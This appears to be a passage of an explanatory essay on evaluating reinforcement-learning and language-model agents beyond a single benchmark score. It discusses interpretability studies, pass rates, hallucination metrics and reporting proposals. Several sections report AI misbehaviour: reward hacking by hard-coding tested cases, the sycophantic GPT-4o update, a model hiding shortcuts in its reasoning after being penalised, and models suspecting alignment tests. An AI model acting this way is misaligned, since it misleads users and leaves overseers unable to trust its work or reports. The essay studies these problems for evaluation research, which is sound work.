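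The way the agent chooses paths doesn't quite match the training reward. The agent loses 0.1 reward for every step, but its path channels don't represent a path's length. It prefers short paths because they connect first, and the researchers exploited this to make it take the longer of two paths. In ordinary levels, an agent that did count steps would often make the same choices and so earn the same return.

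### Look-ahead in a chess network

The chess program Leela Chess Zero normally searches through possible continuations, but its network can also choose a move without searching. *Evidence of Learned Look-Ahead in a Chess-Playing Neural Network* (Jenner, Kapur and colleagues, 2024) tested whether the network itself looks ahead, using about 22,500 puzzles selected because it could solve them and a weaker version could not.

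Their main method, activation patching, copies activations from one run of the network into another. They first ran the network on a puzzle and on an altered copy, in which a small change, such as a missing piece, strongly affected the network's choice of move. They then ran the original puzzle again, but replaced the activations for one square in one layer with those from the altered copy. If the network became less likely to choose the correct move, the original activations must have carried information it needed.

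Activations on the square the player would move to after the opponent's reply were unusually important. Patching them in layer 10 had an average effect equivalent to cutting the correct move's probability from 50% to 13%. Among squares with no obvious role in the puzzle, patching the most sensitive one had an effect equivalent to a fall from 50% to about 37%.

Jenner and colleagues also found a route by which this information reaches the current move. For each position, the network uses about 1.5 million attention weights to control how much information passes from one square to another. In more than a tenth of the puzzles, setting only the weight that links the following move's square to the current move's to zero had an effect at least as large as a fall from 50% to 18%. A probe predicted the player's following move with 92% accuracy, compared with 15% for a probe on an untrained network.

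These results come from tactical puzzles with one clearly best line, all of which the network had solved, so they don't show how often it looks ahead in ordinary games. Its use of look-ahead may vary a lot between positions. Cruz (2025), in *Understanding the learned look-ahead behavior of chess neural networks*, found signs of look-ahead as far as the seventh move of a line, counting both players' moves, but the mechanisms differed between types of position. The part of the network that contains Jenner and colleagues' attention weight mattered most when the opponent's reply landed on the same square as the player's first move, and much less otherwise.

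In positions with two good moves, disturbing the activations for a later move in one line often made the network favour the other line. The network therefore seems to consider alternatives, but Cruz can't say whether this is true planning or sophisticated pattern matching. Probes also found information about the opponent's replies, although patching gave no clear evidence that the network used it directly.

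### Correct moves that don't reach the output

A network can look ahead successfully and still play the wrong move. In *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior*, Sandmann, Lapuschkin and Samek (2025) passed Leela's activations after each layer straight to its output stage to see which move it would choose without the remaining layers. In a tournament between these versions, the Elo rating rose from 1082 after the eleventh of 15 layers to 2268 at the end. But in many puzzles, an earlier layer favoured the correct move and the final output did not.

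Sandmann and colleagues collected 8,648 of these "forgotten" puzzles and repeated the earlier tests on them. The look-ahead mechanism worked much as usual. In 97.0% of the puzzles, the network estimated a higher chance of winning after the correct move than after the one it chose. The correct move usually began a line that involved a sacrifice, and the network mostly chose quieter moves.

The researchers suspected that the network had learned to prefer safe play. They calculated which change in the activations would make it give less weight to the opponent's threats, and applied that change near the end of the network. The network then solved 71.7% of the forgotten puzzles. On a general set of 10,000 puzzles, the share solved rose from 88.6% to 92.4%, although the network now failed some that it had previously solved. This shows that caution contributes to the errors. But not every gain came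 from recovering a forgotten answer, since the same change also solved 34.4% of the puzzles that no layer had solved before. Bold moves tend to win in puzzles, so making the network bolder would help even where it hadn't found the answer.

In *Represented but Not Used*, Luo, Pan and colleagues (2026) found a similar gap in language models that act as agents. On a small grid with obstacles, a probe identified the best move while the model chose a worse one in 34% to 58% of states, depending on the model. The reverse happened in less than 2%. Pushing the activations in the probe's direction had little consistent effect on the models' choices. A second method, which copied how activations naturally change when one action becomes more valuable than another, worked better and raised one model's average reward on simulated shopping tasks from 0.358 to 0.452.

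The title may overstate the result by suggesting that the models represented the better move but did not act on it. Luo and colleagues trained the probe on the correct values, so the probe may have combined facts about the grid that the model did not combine.

### Other training runs and larger networks

A mechanism found in one network may not exist in another, even if the two behave identically. Taufeeque and colleagues checked this for Sokoban and found the same kinds of channels and weights in four more networks trained from different seeds. Sandmann and colleagues found forgotten puzzles in several versions of Leela, but tested the cause in only one.

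The work also becomes harder as networks grow. Taufeeque and colleagues inspected all 96 channels by hand but couldn't interpret 21 of them. Leela's network has about 109 million parameters, and none of the three studies of it fully explains how it looks ahead. Taufeeque and colleagues note that explanations of large language models generally cover simpler algorithms than the one they studied, or apply only to a single prompt. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (2026) adds that most successful explanations come from narrow tasks with fixed inputs, and cites an argument that few have led to better performance. By contrast, researchers can calculate an average return the same way for a network of any size.

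### Checking a planning agent's predictions

Some agents' internal predictions are easy to read, which avoids much of this work. *Beyond Value* (Lam, Tabatabai and colleagues, 2022) studied an agent for Tug-of-War, a strategy game in which two players send troops along two lanes to destroy each other's bases. Before each move, the agent predicts the states that various purchases would lead to and estimates its chance of winning from each. The predictions consist of ordinary quantities such as troop numbers and the health of each base, so people can check them against the game's rules.

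The agent won 80% to 90% of its games against a range of opponents. Its developers searched for impossible events in the predictions it made during one game it lost. Bases cannot regain health, but the agent predicted that the enemy's top base would do so in 26,540 of 103,520 transitions, about a quarter. In 663 predicted states, the agent had a type of soldier on the field without the building needed to produce it.

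Lam and colleagues then asked seven graduate students, who had studied reinforcement learning but had never seen this agent, to write rules. The students trained for half an hour and wrote rules for the rest of the two-hour session. Of their 126 rules, 98 followed from the rules of the game, 12 described things that should usually be true, and 16 were wrong. About two thirds of the usable rules were not adapted from the examples provided. One student wrote that an agent should have no chance of winning in a lane where its base has been destroyed, and the agent's predictions violated this rule.

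The average result against test opponents had not revealed any of these flaws, but it is less clear how much they matter. The developers counted a base as regaining health if it gained more than 5 points out of 2,000, so some of the 26,540 errors may be too small to affect a decision. They also did not test whether the agent won more often with corrected predictions. Lu and colleagues' Pong agents also played well despite badly flawed simulators.

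The method also requires states that people can read. Researchers can't apply it to agents such as MuZero, which plan with learned codes that have no plain meaning, unless they can translate the codes.

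## Transcripts of language-model agents

People can read a language-model agent's trajectory without probes because it is recorded as text. The transcript contains the task, any reasoning the model writes out, the commands it issues and their results. Most benchmarks still report only how many tasks the agent completed.

### From return to pass rate

A language model first learns to predict text from a large collection of documents, then usually learns to imitate good example answers. In the reinforcement learning that follows, as OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes it, the model writes responses to a prompt, reward signals rate them, and training makes highly rated responses more likely and poorly rated ones less likely.

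In mathematics and programming, the rating can often come from an automatic check. A program compares the model's final number with the known answer, or runs the model's code against a set of tests. In the simplest case the reward is 1 if the check succeeds and 0 if it fails, and it arrives only at the end of the episode. Without discounting, each episode's return is then also 1 or 0, so

average return = episodes that pass / all episodes

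This fraction is the pass rate. Benchmarks often report it as pass@1, the chance of solving a task at the first attempt. Artificial Analysis, a firm that tests AI models, estimates it by averaging over repeated attempts, according to its *Intelligence Benchmarking Methodology*. A pass rate is an average return, so it has the same limits.

Suppose a model writes eight solutions to one programming problem and three of them pass. In one common training scheme, each solution's weight is its reward minus the group's average, which is 3/8. Each passing solution gets a weight of +5/8 and each failing one gets −3/8, so training makes the passing solutions more likely and the failing ones less likely. All three passing solutions get the same weight, regardless of how they passed.

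### Two ways to pass the same tests

For example, a function meant to identify leap years might count every year divisible by 4. This is wrong for 1900, because century years are leap years only if they are divisible by 400. The tests check 1900, 2023 and 2024. One agent adds a line that returns "no" if the year is 1900, and another corrects the rule. Both versions pass every test and earn a reward of 1, but the first still counts 2100 as a leap year.

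The first agent's fix is reward hacking, which means gaining reward in a way that defeats the purpose of the task. Training can favour it. If hard-coding the tested cases always works and a real repair works 60% of the time, a model that always hard-codes has an average return of 1, while one that always attempts a real repair has 0.6. This can happen without anyone intending it, and Skalse and colleagues' theorem on hackable rewards suggests that some mismatch between the reward and the task's purpose will nearly always exist.

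A test for 2100 would expose the first agent, unless the agent could see the test and hard-code that case too. Some benchmarks therefore keep tests hidden. In Terminal-Bench 4.0, a set of 66 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands, the tests also run in a separate container from the agent, so the agent can't pass by editing them.

Cherep and colleagues, who use a similar pair of coding agents, suggest measuring the size of an edit, the complexity of its control structure and its generality. Size wouldn't distinguish the two agents on the leap-year function, since both change about one line, but a programmer who read the edits would see the difference immediately.

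The difference isn't always visible in the finished work. In another of their examples, two customer-service agents both get "satisfied" ratings, one by working through the complaint and the other by immediately offering a full refund. The evaluator needs to read the conversations to tell them apart. The first agent should take longer over difficult complaints, while the second agent's conversations would be short whatever the problem.

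### Finding rare conduct in transcripts

*When Agents Slow Down* (Liu, Mang and colleagues, 2026) points out that SWE-bench, a widely used programming benchmark, returns one pass-or-fail verdict and discards the trajectory. An evaluator who keeps the trajectories still has to read enough of them to find rare hacks. If 2% of an agent's successes are hacks, an evaluator who reads 20 successes at random has a 67% chance (0.98^20) of finding none. Getting that chance below 5% requires reading about 150 trajectories, each of which can run to hundreds of steps.

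Evaluators can have a program read the transcripts instead of a person, but its errors matter when hacks are rare. Suppose 20 of 1,000 successes are hacks, and the program catches 90% of hacks and wrongly flags 3% of honest solutions. It will flag 18 hacks and about 29 honest solutions. Fewer than four in ten flags are correct, and counting every flag as a hack would give a hacking rate of nearly 5%, when the true rate is 2%. The program is still useful, because a person can check 47 transcripts much more easily than 1,000.

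Artificial Analysis uses a scanner of this kind in FrontierCode 2.0, where agents make changes to real open-source projects. An attempt scores 0 if the scanner flags the agent for looking up the solution. This makes a pass stronger evidence that the agent solved the task itself, but a mistaken flag gives a 0 to an agent that didn't look up the solution.

Another of the firm's tests, AutomationBench-AA, gives agents office work in simulated versions of programs such as Gmail and Salesforce. Each task has objectives to complete and guardrails, which are conditions that hold at the start and that the agent must not break. An agent that breaks any guardrail scores 0. Otherwise, its score is the share of objectives it completed.

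This is a sensible way to stop an agent from gaining by causing damage, but it combines two kinds of failure in one number. An agent that does four of every five tasks perfectly and breaks a guardrail in the fifth scores 80%, the same as an agent that never breaks a guardrail and completes 80% of the objectives in every task. A company automating its payroll would probably prefer the second agent. The checks also cover only the final state of the programs, so an agent could delete a record and restore it without losing points, and only the transcript would show the deletion.

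### Progress within a run

A final verdict also omits how the agent's results changed over time. Liu and colleagues studied open-ended tasks, such as packing shapes tightly or speeding up a program, where every submission gets a numerical score. They tracked each agent's best result so far over sessions of up to 100 million tokens, the fragments of words that language models read and write. To compare results across tasks, they treated each agent at each token budget as a separate player and fitted Elo ratings.

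For comparison, they considered an agent that starts from scratch every time and keeps its best attempt. Suppose that one batch has n such attempts and another has m. The best of all n + m attempts is equally likely to be any of them, so the first batch contains it with probability n / (n + m). Those are odds of n to m, which under Elo correspond to a gap of

400 × log₁₀(n / m)

Independent attempts therefore gain 400 points for every tenfold increase in tokens, whatever the task, as long as ties are impossible.

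The researchers ran four agents on 14 problems, five times each. Several agents initially gained more than 400 points per tenfold increase in budget, but at the largest budgets, with results pooled across all the problems, every agent was gaining more slowly than that. At that point, starting afresh would have gained more than continuing. On one packing problem, three sessions sharing 100 million tokens scored 264 points higher than one long session and 355 points higher than ten short ones.

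The sample has only fourteen problems, and the agents used models that their developers have since replaced. The method still shows differences that a final score hides, because two agents can finish with the same score when one is still improving and the other stopped improving hours earlier.

### Altered web shops

A transcript doesn't show what an agent would have done if the web pages it saw had been different. To find out, Cherep, Ma and colleagues built a program that rewrites the pages of a simulated online shop before an agent receives them (*A Framework for Studying AI Agent Behavior*, 2025).

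The agent had two similar products open in separate tabs and had to put the better one in the cart. In the main experiment, the researchers used 50 pairs of products and ten sentences, such as "This product is a best seller!" or a claim that the review site Wirecutter recommended the product. They tested each pair with each sentence added to the first product, the second or neither, for a total of 1,500 trials per model. They repeated this with pairs whose ratings were equal, then with the prices made equal too. Altogether they tested 17 models in more than 80,000 trials. They also paid 30 people to make 50 choices each between the original pairs.

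A benchmark that checked only whether the agent had put a suitable product in the cart would pass either choice. The table gives the change, in percentage points, in the chance of choosing a product that has each property:

| Chooser | Viewed first | Higher rated | Cheaper | Added sentence | Cheaper, equal ratings | Added sentence, equal ratings and prices |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −9.2 | 46.7 | 32.5 | 37.2 | 20.4 | 55.9 |
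| GPT-5 | 16.7 | 61.8 | 24.5 | 13.4 | 75.5 | 53.3 |
| o3 | 13.4 | 77.6 | 15.2 | 7.7 | 83.3 | 48.4 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 5.2 | 64.7 | 30.2 | 1.4 | 93.2 | 9.7 |
| GPT-4.1 Nano | 88.8 | 2.9 | −0.9 | 0.5 | 1.3 | 0.0 |
| People | 4.0 | 5.0 | 9.4 | 9.9 | – | – |

GPT-4.1 Nano chose the product it viewed first about 94% of the time, almost regardless of anything else. Most other models followed the ratings. When the ratings were equal, many chose by price, and o3's preference for the cheaper product rose from 15 to 83 points. When the researchers also made the displayed prices equal, the preference for the product that had been cheaper largely disappeared, so the agents were responding to the displayed price rather than to some other difference between cheap and expensive products.

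The comparison with people is weaker than the researchers claim. They write that the agents' biases exceed people's on every dimension they measured, and in their later position paper Cherep and colleagues repeat that agents are far more sensitive to all of these signals. But in the original pairs, the only ones that people saw, 9 of the 17 models reacted less than people did to the added sentences. The average size of the four effects was the only measure on which every model was more sensitive than people, at about 7 points for people and between 13 and 31 for the models. Most of the 13 points for Claude 3.5 Haiku, the lowest of the models, came from a tendency to choose the product it viewed second. The human figures are also imprecise because there were only 30 people, and only the effect of the added sentences was statistically significant among them. There is good evidence that most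 models reacted much more strongly than people to ratings, but whether they reacted more strongly to the added sentences depends on the model.

How many of these choices were mistakes is also debatable. The agents knew nothing about the user's preferences, and a better rating or a lower price is a reasonable basis for a choice. If two products have the same price and rating, an expert's recommendation may be the best information available, and "Buy 1 Get 1 Free" is a real benefit. But no user would want the order of the tabs to decide a purchase.

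In a further experiment on six models, the researchers told the agents how the user felt about experts. The added sentences lost nearly all their influence when the user was said to distrust experts, and the agents followed them almost every time when the user was said to value experts. It is reassuring that a user can correct the behaviour with a single line, but the stated preference largely overrode everything else, and a person who values expert advice may still care about the price. Larger differences in price or rating also didn't have much more effect than small ones, so the agents seem to have responded to which product was cheaper or better rated, but not to the size of the difference.

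### An overall rank and a guessing rate

Artificial Analysis combines nine tests into an Intelligence Index. It ranked GPT-6.2 Astra second overall in *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (November 2026). It also reported that the model, at its maximum effort setting, guessed on 59% of the questions it could not answer correctly on AA-Omniscience, a test of factual knowledge.

The firm calls this figure the hallucination rate. Leaving partly correct answers aside, it is

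hallucination rate = wrong answers / (all questions − correct answers)

The test has 3,000 questions, and a model may decline to answer. A model with 1,500 correct answers, 885 wrong answers and 615 refusals would have a rate of 885/1,500, or 59%.

The index includes this test, with a weight of 10% for the share of correct answers and 5% for the share of unknown questions on which the model did not guess. A model that guesses on 59% of unknown questions earns about 2 of those 5 points. A model that never guesses earns all 5, but the first model could make up the difference of about 3 points by scoring 20 percentage points higher on FrontierCode 2.0. Astra's second place is therefore very weak evidence of how often it guesses.

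However, the small weight is a stronger incentive than it looks. For a model that gets half the questions right, declining to answer instead of giving a wrong answer adds 1/300 of a point to the index, the same as one more correct answer. A difference of three points can matter near the top of the table. The commentator Zvi Mowshowitz reports in *Astra 6.2’s Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that the leading models tie at 62 if Claude Fable 5.2, the first-placed model, runs below its maximum setting.

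Artificial Analysis (2025) argued when it introduced the test that grading without a penalty for wrong answers encourages models to attempt every question. If p is the chance that a guess is right, guessing scores p on average and declining scores 0, so guessing is better whenever p is above 0. The test's net score subtracts a point for each wrong answer, so guessing scores p − (1 − p), or 2p − 1, on average, which is positive only if the model is more likely to be right than wrong.

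Even that score can favour a model that guesses a lot. In the November 2025 results reported in The Decoder's *Gemini 3 Pro tops new AI reliability benchmark*, Gemini 3 Pro came first with a net score of 13. It answered 53% of the questions correctly and had a hallucination rate of 88%. Claude 4.1 Opus came second with 4.8, answering only 36% correctly but with one of the lowest hallucination rates.

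These figures imply that Gemini answered about 40% of the questions incorrectly and Claude about 31%. But Gemini also gave many more correct answers, so about 43% of the answers it gave were wrong, compared with 46% of Claude's. Someone who got an answer would have been slightly better off with Gemini, even though it guessed more. The hallucination rate measures how often a model gives a wrong answer rather than none on questions it fails to answer correctly, which isn't the same as how far to trust the answers it gives.

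The rate can also change without a loss of knowledge. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported a rate of 51% for GPT-6 Astra, down from 92% for GPT-5.6 Sol, with no drop in accuracy. (The firm has used two versions of the test whose scores aren't comparable, so 51% and the later model's 59% don't necessarily show an increase.)

Mowshowitz finds GPT-6.2 Astra extremely intelligent but poor at working out what the user wanted, and very good at producing what an AI grader will like. This is one commentator's judgement, based partly on other users' reactions, and not a measurement. It matters for the ranking because tests graded by language models make up 35% of the index. One of these tests, AA-Briefcase, uses judges from three companies, which guards against a judge favouring its own company's models but not against preferences that all the judges share. Another, FrontierCode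 2.0, has the same weight in the index but only one judge, OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna.

### The sycophantic GPT-4o

In April 2025, OpenAI released an update to GPT‑4o, then a main model in ChatGPT, and withdrew it within days. The new version was sycophantic. It flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and encouraged impulsive actions. About 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

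OpenAI later explained that this got through its checks because the company had combined several changes that had each looked beneficial alone. One was a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI believes that together the changes weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

Before the release, OpenAI's automatic evaluations generally looked good, and users in a small trial seemed to like the new model. Some of the company's expert testers, who talk to each model at length before a launch, said its behaviour felt slightly off, but they were more concerned about its tone and style and didn't name sycophancy. None of the evaluations required for release measured sycophancy. OpenAI chose the favourable results over the testers' impressions and launched the model.

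The trial was a weaker check than it seemed because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal the company had just added to training. A model trained to get more approval will tend to do well on a test that measures approval, even if its advice hasn't improved.

OpenAI concluded that it should have paid closer attention to the testers, who had noticed something that the company had no metric for. It promised to add tests for sycophancy and to let concerns about behaviour block a launch even when the metrics look good. One case can't establish that testers' impressions are generally better than metrics, since a company has little reason to publish cases where testers had misgivings and the model turned out fine.

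### Hidden shortcuts and suspected tests

Measures of behaviour can also become misleading once training acts on them. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally penalised the model's written reasoning for shortcuts. The model openly discussed shortcuts 61% less often, but the share of its shortcuts that it didn't mention rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. A reviewer who counted only open mentions in the transcripts would have reported a large improvement. Google gives this as an example of why it doesn't penalise what a model writes in its reasoning.

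Transcripts may be getting less informative. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that models increasingly solve hard problems without visible reasoning and can better control what their reasoning shows when asked to. The institute also found that models often suspect they are being tested. In 96% of cases, a pre-release version of Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.2 considered that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

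A model's suspicion that it is being tested doesn't prove that it behaved differently as a result. But if it did, good behaviour in the test would be poor evidence of how it behaves elsewhere, and reading more transcripts from the same test wouldn't help. An evaluator would need to vary how much the situation looks like a test, as Cherep and colleagues varied the shop's pages, and see whether the behaviour changes.

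## Proposals for reporting more than a score, and objections to them

Most experiments that look beyond a score are one-off studies of a suspected problem. Several researchers have proposed making such checks a routine part of evaluation. Some of their proposals describe learning algorithms, while others describe trained agents or systems that people already use.

### Measuring how an algorithm learns

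Patterson and colleagues make the least demanding proposal. They recommend looking at several measures while getting to know an algorithm, and say that most experiments should include measures of behaviour, such as which states an agent visits. Researchers needn't publish all these measures.

Patterson and colleagues suggest other ways to summarise performance. For an agent that lands a helicopter, the worst landing after training may matter more than the average one. Someone who needs a stable agent could count how often it falls back below a score it has already reached. Such measures need careful definitions, because a poor agent may pass a threshold by luck. If it has a 20% chance of passing each time, the chance of three passes in a row is 0.8%. Patterson and colleagues suggest requiring three, but admit they have no theoretical reason for choosing that number.

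Nkhumise's (2026) Sheffield dissertation, *Multi-faceted Performance Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, goes further and ranks algorithms on six measures. Two of them, the average return and the agent's observed movement, cover what the dissertation calls long-term consequences. Another two cover robustness by measuring how steady the results are during and between training runs, and how much they depend on tuning the algorithm's settings for each task.

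The last two cover exploration and treat training as a path from one policy to the next. The distance between two policies depends on how much their visit frequencies differ. *How Does Your RL Agent Explore?* (2024) defines the "effort of sequential learning" as the length of the path divided by the direct distance from the first policy to the best one. If the path is 60 units long and those two policies are 4 units apart, the effort is 15. The "optimal movement ratio" is the share of updates that bring the policy closer to the best one.

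Nkhumise tried the framework on a simulated robot arm that had to reach for a ball, training three algorithms six times each. TD3 had the highest average return, slightly ahead of SAC. But SAC's arm moved smoothly, while TD3's often quivered, and SAC ranked first on all five of the other measures. An engineer choosing by return alone would have picked TD3. (Smooth movement isn't a fixed property of SAC, which learned jerky commands in Raffin and colleagues' walking robots.)

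Five wins out of six is weaker evidence of an overall difference than it looks. Nkhumise uses a sign test, which calculates how often coin tosses would produce such a one-sided count. The probability of five or more wins out of six is 7/64, or 11%. SAC beat the third algorithm, DDPG, on all six measures, which would happen by chance with a probability of 1/64, or 1.6%. The dissertation sets its significance threshold at 1%, so even winning on all six measures could not have reached it.

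The count also depends on how the measures are grouped. The reliability ranking combines five other rankings, in which SAC came first three times and last twice. TD3 came first twice, second twice and last once, so the two have the same average rank. If reliability counts as a tie, SAC wins four of the remaining five measures, and the probability rises to 19%. Nkhumise also points out that one of the reliability measures did not reflect a sudden collapse in a TD3 run, because it ranks algorithms by their median run.

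Most of the framework helps a researcher choose a training method. It is less useful to a customer with one finished agent, who needs to know how the agent acts and has little interest in how it learned.

### Reward Reports and retraining

Gilbert, Lambert and colleagues (2022), in *Reward Reports for Reinforcement Learning*, propose a document that designers keep up to date while a system is in use. Its six sections cover the system's basic details, its goals, the people and institutions it affects, its implementation, its evaluation and its maintenance.

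In the section on goals, designers list the performance metrics that the reward includes, the oversight metrics that it leaves out but somebody still needs to watch, and any known ways to game the reward. The maintenance section sets triggers for reviewing the report, such as an oversight metric crossing a safety limit, and includes a log of changes. For BlenderBot 3, a chatbot that Meta released in 2022, the questions include what outputs would make its designers take it offline and who could veto its operation.

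A Reward Report is useful mainly because designers commit in advance to what would count as a problem, which makes a bad result harder to explain away later. The report doesn't test anything by itself.

Cherep and colleagues want evaluators to use behavioural tests to change the agent. The evaluator runs a test that reveals something the task score misses. The developer then turns the finding into a reward, a constraint, new training data or a rule for choosing between models, retrains the agent, and repeats the test on new cases. Meanwhile, evaluators keep examining agents in use for properties nobody has thought to test. For the agent that hard-coded leap years, a developer could penalise code that mentions tested values, then check on new problems whether the agent repairs the rule or just hides its shortcuts better.

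Training on a behavioural measure is known to produce hidden shortcuts, and *What Broke & Why* describes another problem with it. The paper's example reward adds up five components, one for a correct answer and four for good behaviour such as searching for evidence. An agent can earn the behaviour components whether or not its answer is right. Suppose a correct answer earns 0.4 and good behaviour up to 0.6. An agent that searches diligently but answers wrongly can then earn more than one that answers correctly from memory. Rewarding behaviour only when the answer is right would prevent this, though an agent could still search just for show. It therefore seems wise to keep some measures out of training, as Reward Reports do with oversight metrics.

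### How far the proposals have spread

There is little evidence that developers have adopted any of these proposals. The Reward Reports website says that many questions remain about where the framework applies, and advertises for interns to help build it. Gilbert and colleagues wrote the best-known examples themselves, with help from BlenderBot's designers. *Dynamic Documentation for AI Systems* (2023) discusses the idea. Lambert, one of its originators, teaches it in an online course from the AI company Hugging Face, and writes in *Deep RL Course documentation* that the burden of documentation falls on the public because corporations are largely unregulated. But outsiders can't fill in most of a Reward Report unless the company publishes the details.

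*The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng and colleagues, 2026) covers what developers had published about 30 widely used agents by the end of 2025. Only nine agents had published results on capability benchmarks. Four had their own system card, a document describing an agent's abilities and risks, and 25 had no published results from internal safety tests. Developers may have tested more than they published, but buyers of most of these agents couldn't find even a benchmark score for the agent itself, so the lack of behavioural evidence is part of a wider lack of information.

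*Robust Agents in Open-Ended Worlds* recommends publishing examples of an agent's behaviour along with the median reward. For safety-critical tasks, the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* recommends reporting the average loss in the worst few percent of cases. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (2026) adopts the four dimensions that Rabanser and colleagues proposed, and adds recoverability and governability for agents that keep a memory or act on outside systems.

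### A one-page report on a warehouse robot

Suppose that a company is thinking of replacing the hand-written route planner in its warehouse robots with a learned policy. The robots carry bins to packing stations. The reward is 1 point for each bin delivered, minus 5 for each collision, and an episode is a simulated one-hour shift. The company tests both controllers for 1,000 shifts, with these invented results:

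| Measure | Route planner | Learned policy | Decision it could alter |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average return | 48 | 52 | Whether to consider the learned policy at all |
| Spread (middle 90% of shifts) | 45 to 51 | 38 to 60 | How many spare robots to keep for busy hours |
| Worst shift | 41 | −18 | Whether to add an automatic stop after a collision |
| Encounters in which the robot passes within half a metre of a worker | 1% | 12% | Whether people can share the aisles with robots |
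| Sudden stops per hour | 20 | 140 | How often to service the brakes |
| Bins delivered correctly after two stations swap places | 99% | 8% | Whether the company can rearrange the warehouse without retraining |
| Trips that change when researchers erase the destination code from the network's activations | – | 3% | What to vary when retraining |

If the company looked only at average return, it would install the learned policy. But in its worst shift, the policy delivered 12 bins and had six collisions, for a return of 12 − 30 = −18. One such shift in 1,000 lowers the average by only 0.07 points. At that rate, however, the company would see such a shift about every three days if it ran 20 robots for 16 hours a day. The rate can't be estimated reliably from a single case, but the collisions are reason enough to watch the recording.

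When the two stations swapped places, the learned policy took nearly all the affected bins to the old locations without hitting anything. It could still navigate, but it was heading to the wrong place. It might have memorised where each station stands, or used another clue, such as the colour of the bin, if each station always received one colour in training. Erasing the destination code from the network hardly changed its routes, which suggests it was using another clue. The company should therefore vary the bin colours in training as well as the station positions. The company could also have tested the policy on bins with blank codes, probably with less effort. Erasing the code from the network is most useful when the input is hard to change.

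The first three lines need no extra simulation, and the next two need only some analysis of the same recordings. The sixth requires new shifts, and the last requires a specialist. A company that never moves its packing stations could leave out both. A line is worth the effort only if some possible result would change what the company does.

### Benchmarks and progress

Cherep and colleagues accept that competitive benchmarks have driven much of the progress in machine learning. Rival groups can use a shared task and a single number to see whose method works better, and weaker methods are abandoned. Elo ratings have also predicted the results of larger training runs. Cherep and colleagues don't want to replace such competition, which they argue works well when the score identifies the property of interest, but they think the score often fails to do that.

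Extra measures would be largely redundant if other good properties tended to improve along with the score. Rabanser and colleagues found that over 24 months of model releases, accuracy rose much more than their overall measure of reliability. This is evidence against redundancy, but part of the gap may come from how they define reliability. An agent that fails every task every time gets the highest possible score for outcome consistency. If it improves until it has a 50% chance of success on each task, its consistency falls to zero, though any user would prefer the improved agent.

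### Whether reward or outcomes are enough

In 2021, Silver and colleagues argued that maximising a suitable reward could be enough to produce intelligent behaviour. Cherep and colleagues answer that a high return is not enough to show that an agent behaves well, and that treating it as enough confuses learning with evaluation. They argue that a reward can produce a skill without showing how the agent uses it or whether it will carry over to new conditions.

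The objection would be stronger if a reward function included everything anyone cared about, including risk, and an evaluator could average it over every situation the agent would ever meet. Nobody would then have a reason to prefer one of two agents with the same return. This seems right, but both assumptions are very demanding. Nobody can list every important property in advance, and even in CoinRun, where the designers rewarded exactly what they wanted, the average covered only levels with the coin at the end.

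A related objection is that only outcomes matter. Cherep and colleagues describe two negotiators who win the same discount, one by persuasion and the other by threats. A critic might say the threats matter only if they cause harm later, for instance if the supplier refuses to deal with the company again. Cherep and colleagues defend behaviour as a guide to later results, but on the critic's view this defence justifies only the measures that predict those results.

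Some plausible measures fail that test. *Behavioural Quality Is Not Learning Utility* (2026) tested whether measures of behaviour could identify which models of human behaviour would be most useful for training robots. No measure did so reliably in both settings studied, object handovers and highway driving. One measure, called density, worked well for handovers but poorly in most highway experiments that represented the behaviour in the same way. The study concerns models of people rather than finished agents, so it shows that a sensible-looking measure can be a poor guide to results, but it doesn't count against behavioural measures in general.

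### Cost, comparability and selective reporting

Some extra measures take a lot of computing time. To find out how sensitive each algorithm was to its settings, Nkhumise tried nine combinations of settings on five versions of the task, with 50 runs of each. Even after simplifications to save computing time, this took 2,250 runs per algorithm, compared with six for its learning curve. Measures taken from existing recordings need far less computing time, so the objection applies only to some measures.

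Comparing agents is harder, because returns, distances and counts of sudden stops have no common unit. Nkhumise therefore compares ranks, which ignore the size of each difference. TD3 was about 15 times as sensitive to its settings as SAC, while their optimal movement ratios were 0.53 and 0.56, a difference well within the spread between runs. The sign test counts each of these as one win for SAC. Showing the separate results and letting readers decide which matter to them would be more informative, but it gives up the single ranking that makes benchmarks convenient.

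Plain scores aren't always as comparable as they look, either. Tomilin and colleagues changed one setting that limits how far each update can shift a policy. On one task, this raised the reward of three algorithms from between 25 and 34 to about 81, enough to overtake another algorithm. A ranking by reward may therefore partly reflect how carefully researchers tuned each algorithm.

A longer list of measures also gives developers more chances to advertise whichever one makes their agent look best. Patterson and colleagues warn researchers not to search for a metric on which their algorithm wins. They recommend choosing the measures in an exploratory phase and then running the final comparison in additional or different environments. This works if researchers keep to it, but Staufer and colleagues found that companies disclose safety evidence selectively. A customer or regulator could prevent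 some selective reporting by naming the measures before the tests begin. A single agreed benchmark does have the advantage of leaving less room for such choices.

### When a score is enough

A score is enough when it measures the property that matters and the agent's use will resemble the test. Someone who wants a chess program to beat other chess programs can reasonably choose by win rate against them. Someone who needs the fastest correct solution to a puzzle, and can check every answer, can reasonably choose by speed. Both need enough games or puzzles to rule out luck. Making a test resemble real use is harder with language models, because they often identify a prompt as a possible test.

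A score can also be enough for one stage of a project. If the warehouse company trained 50 versions of its policy overnight, it could sensibly rank them by average return. It would need the full page only for the two or three it might deploy among its workers.
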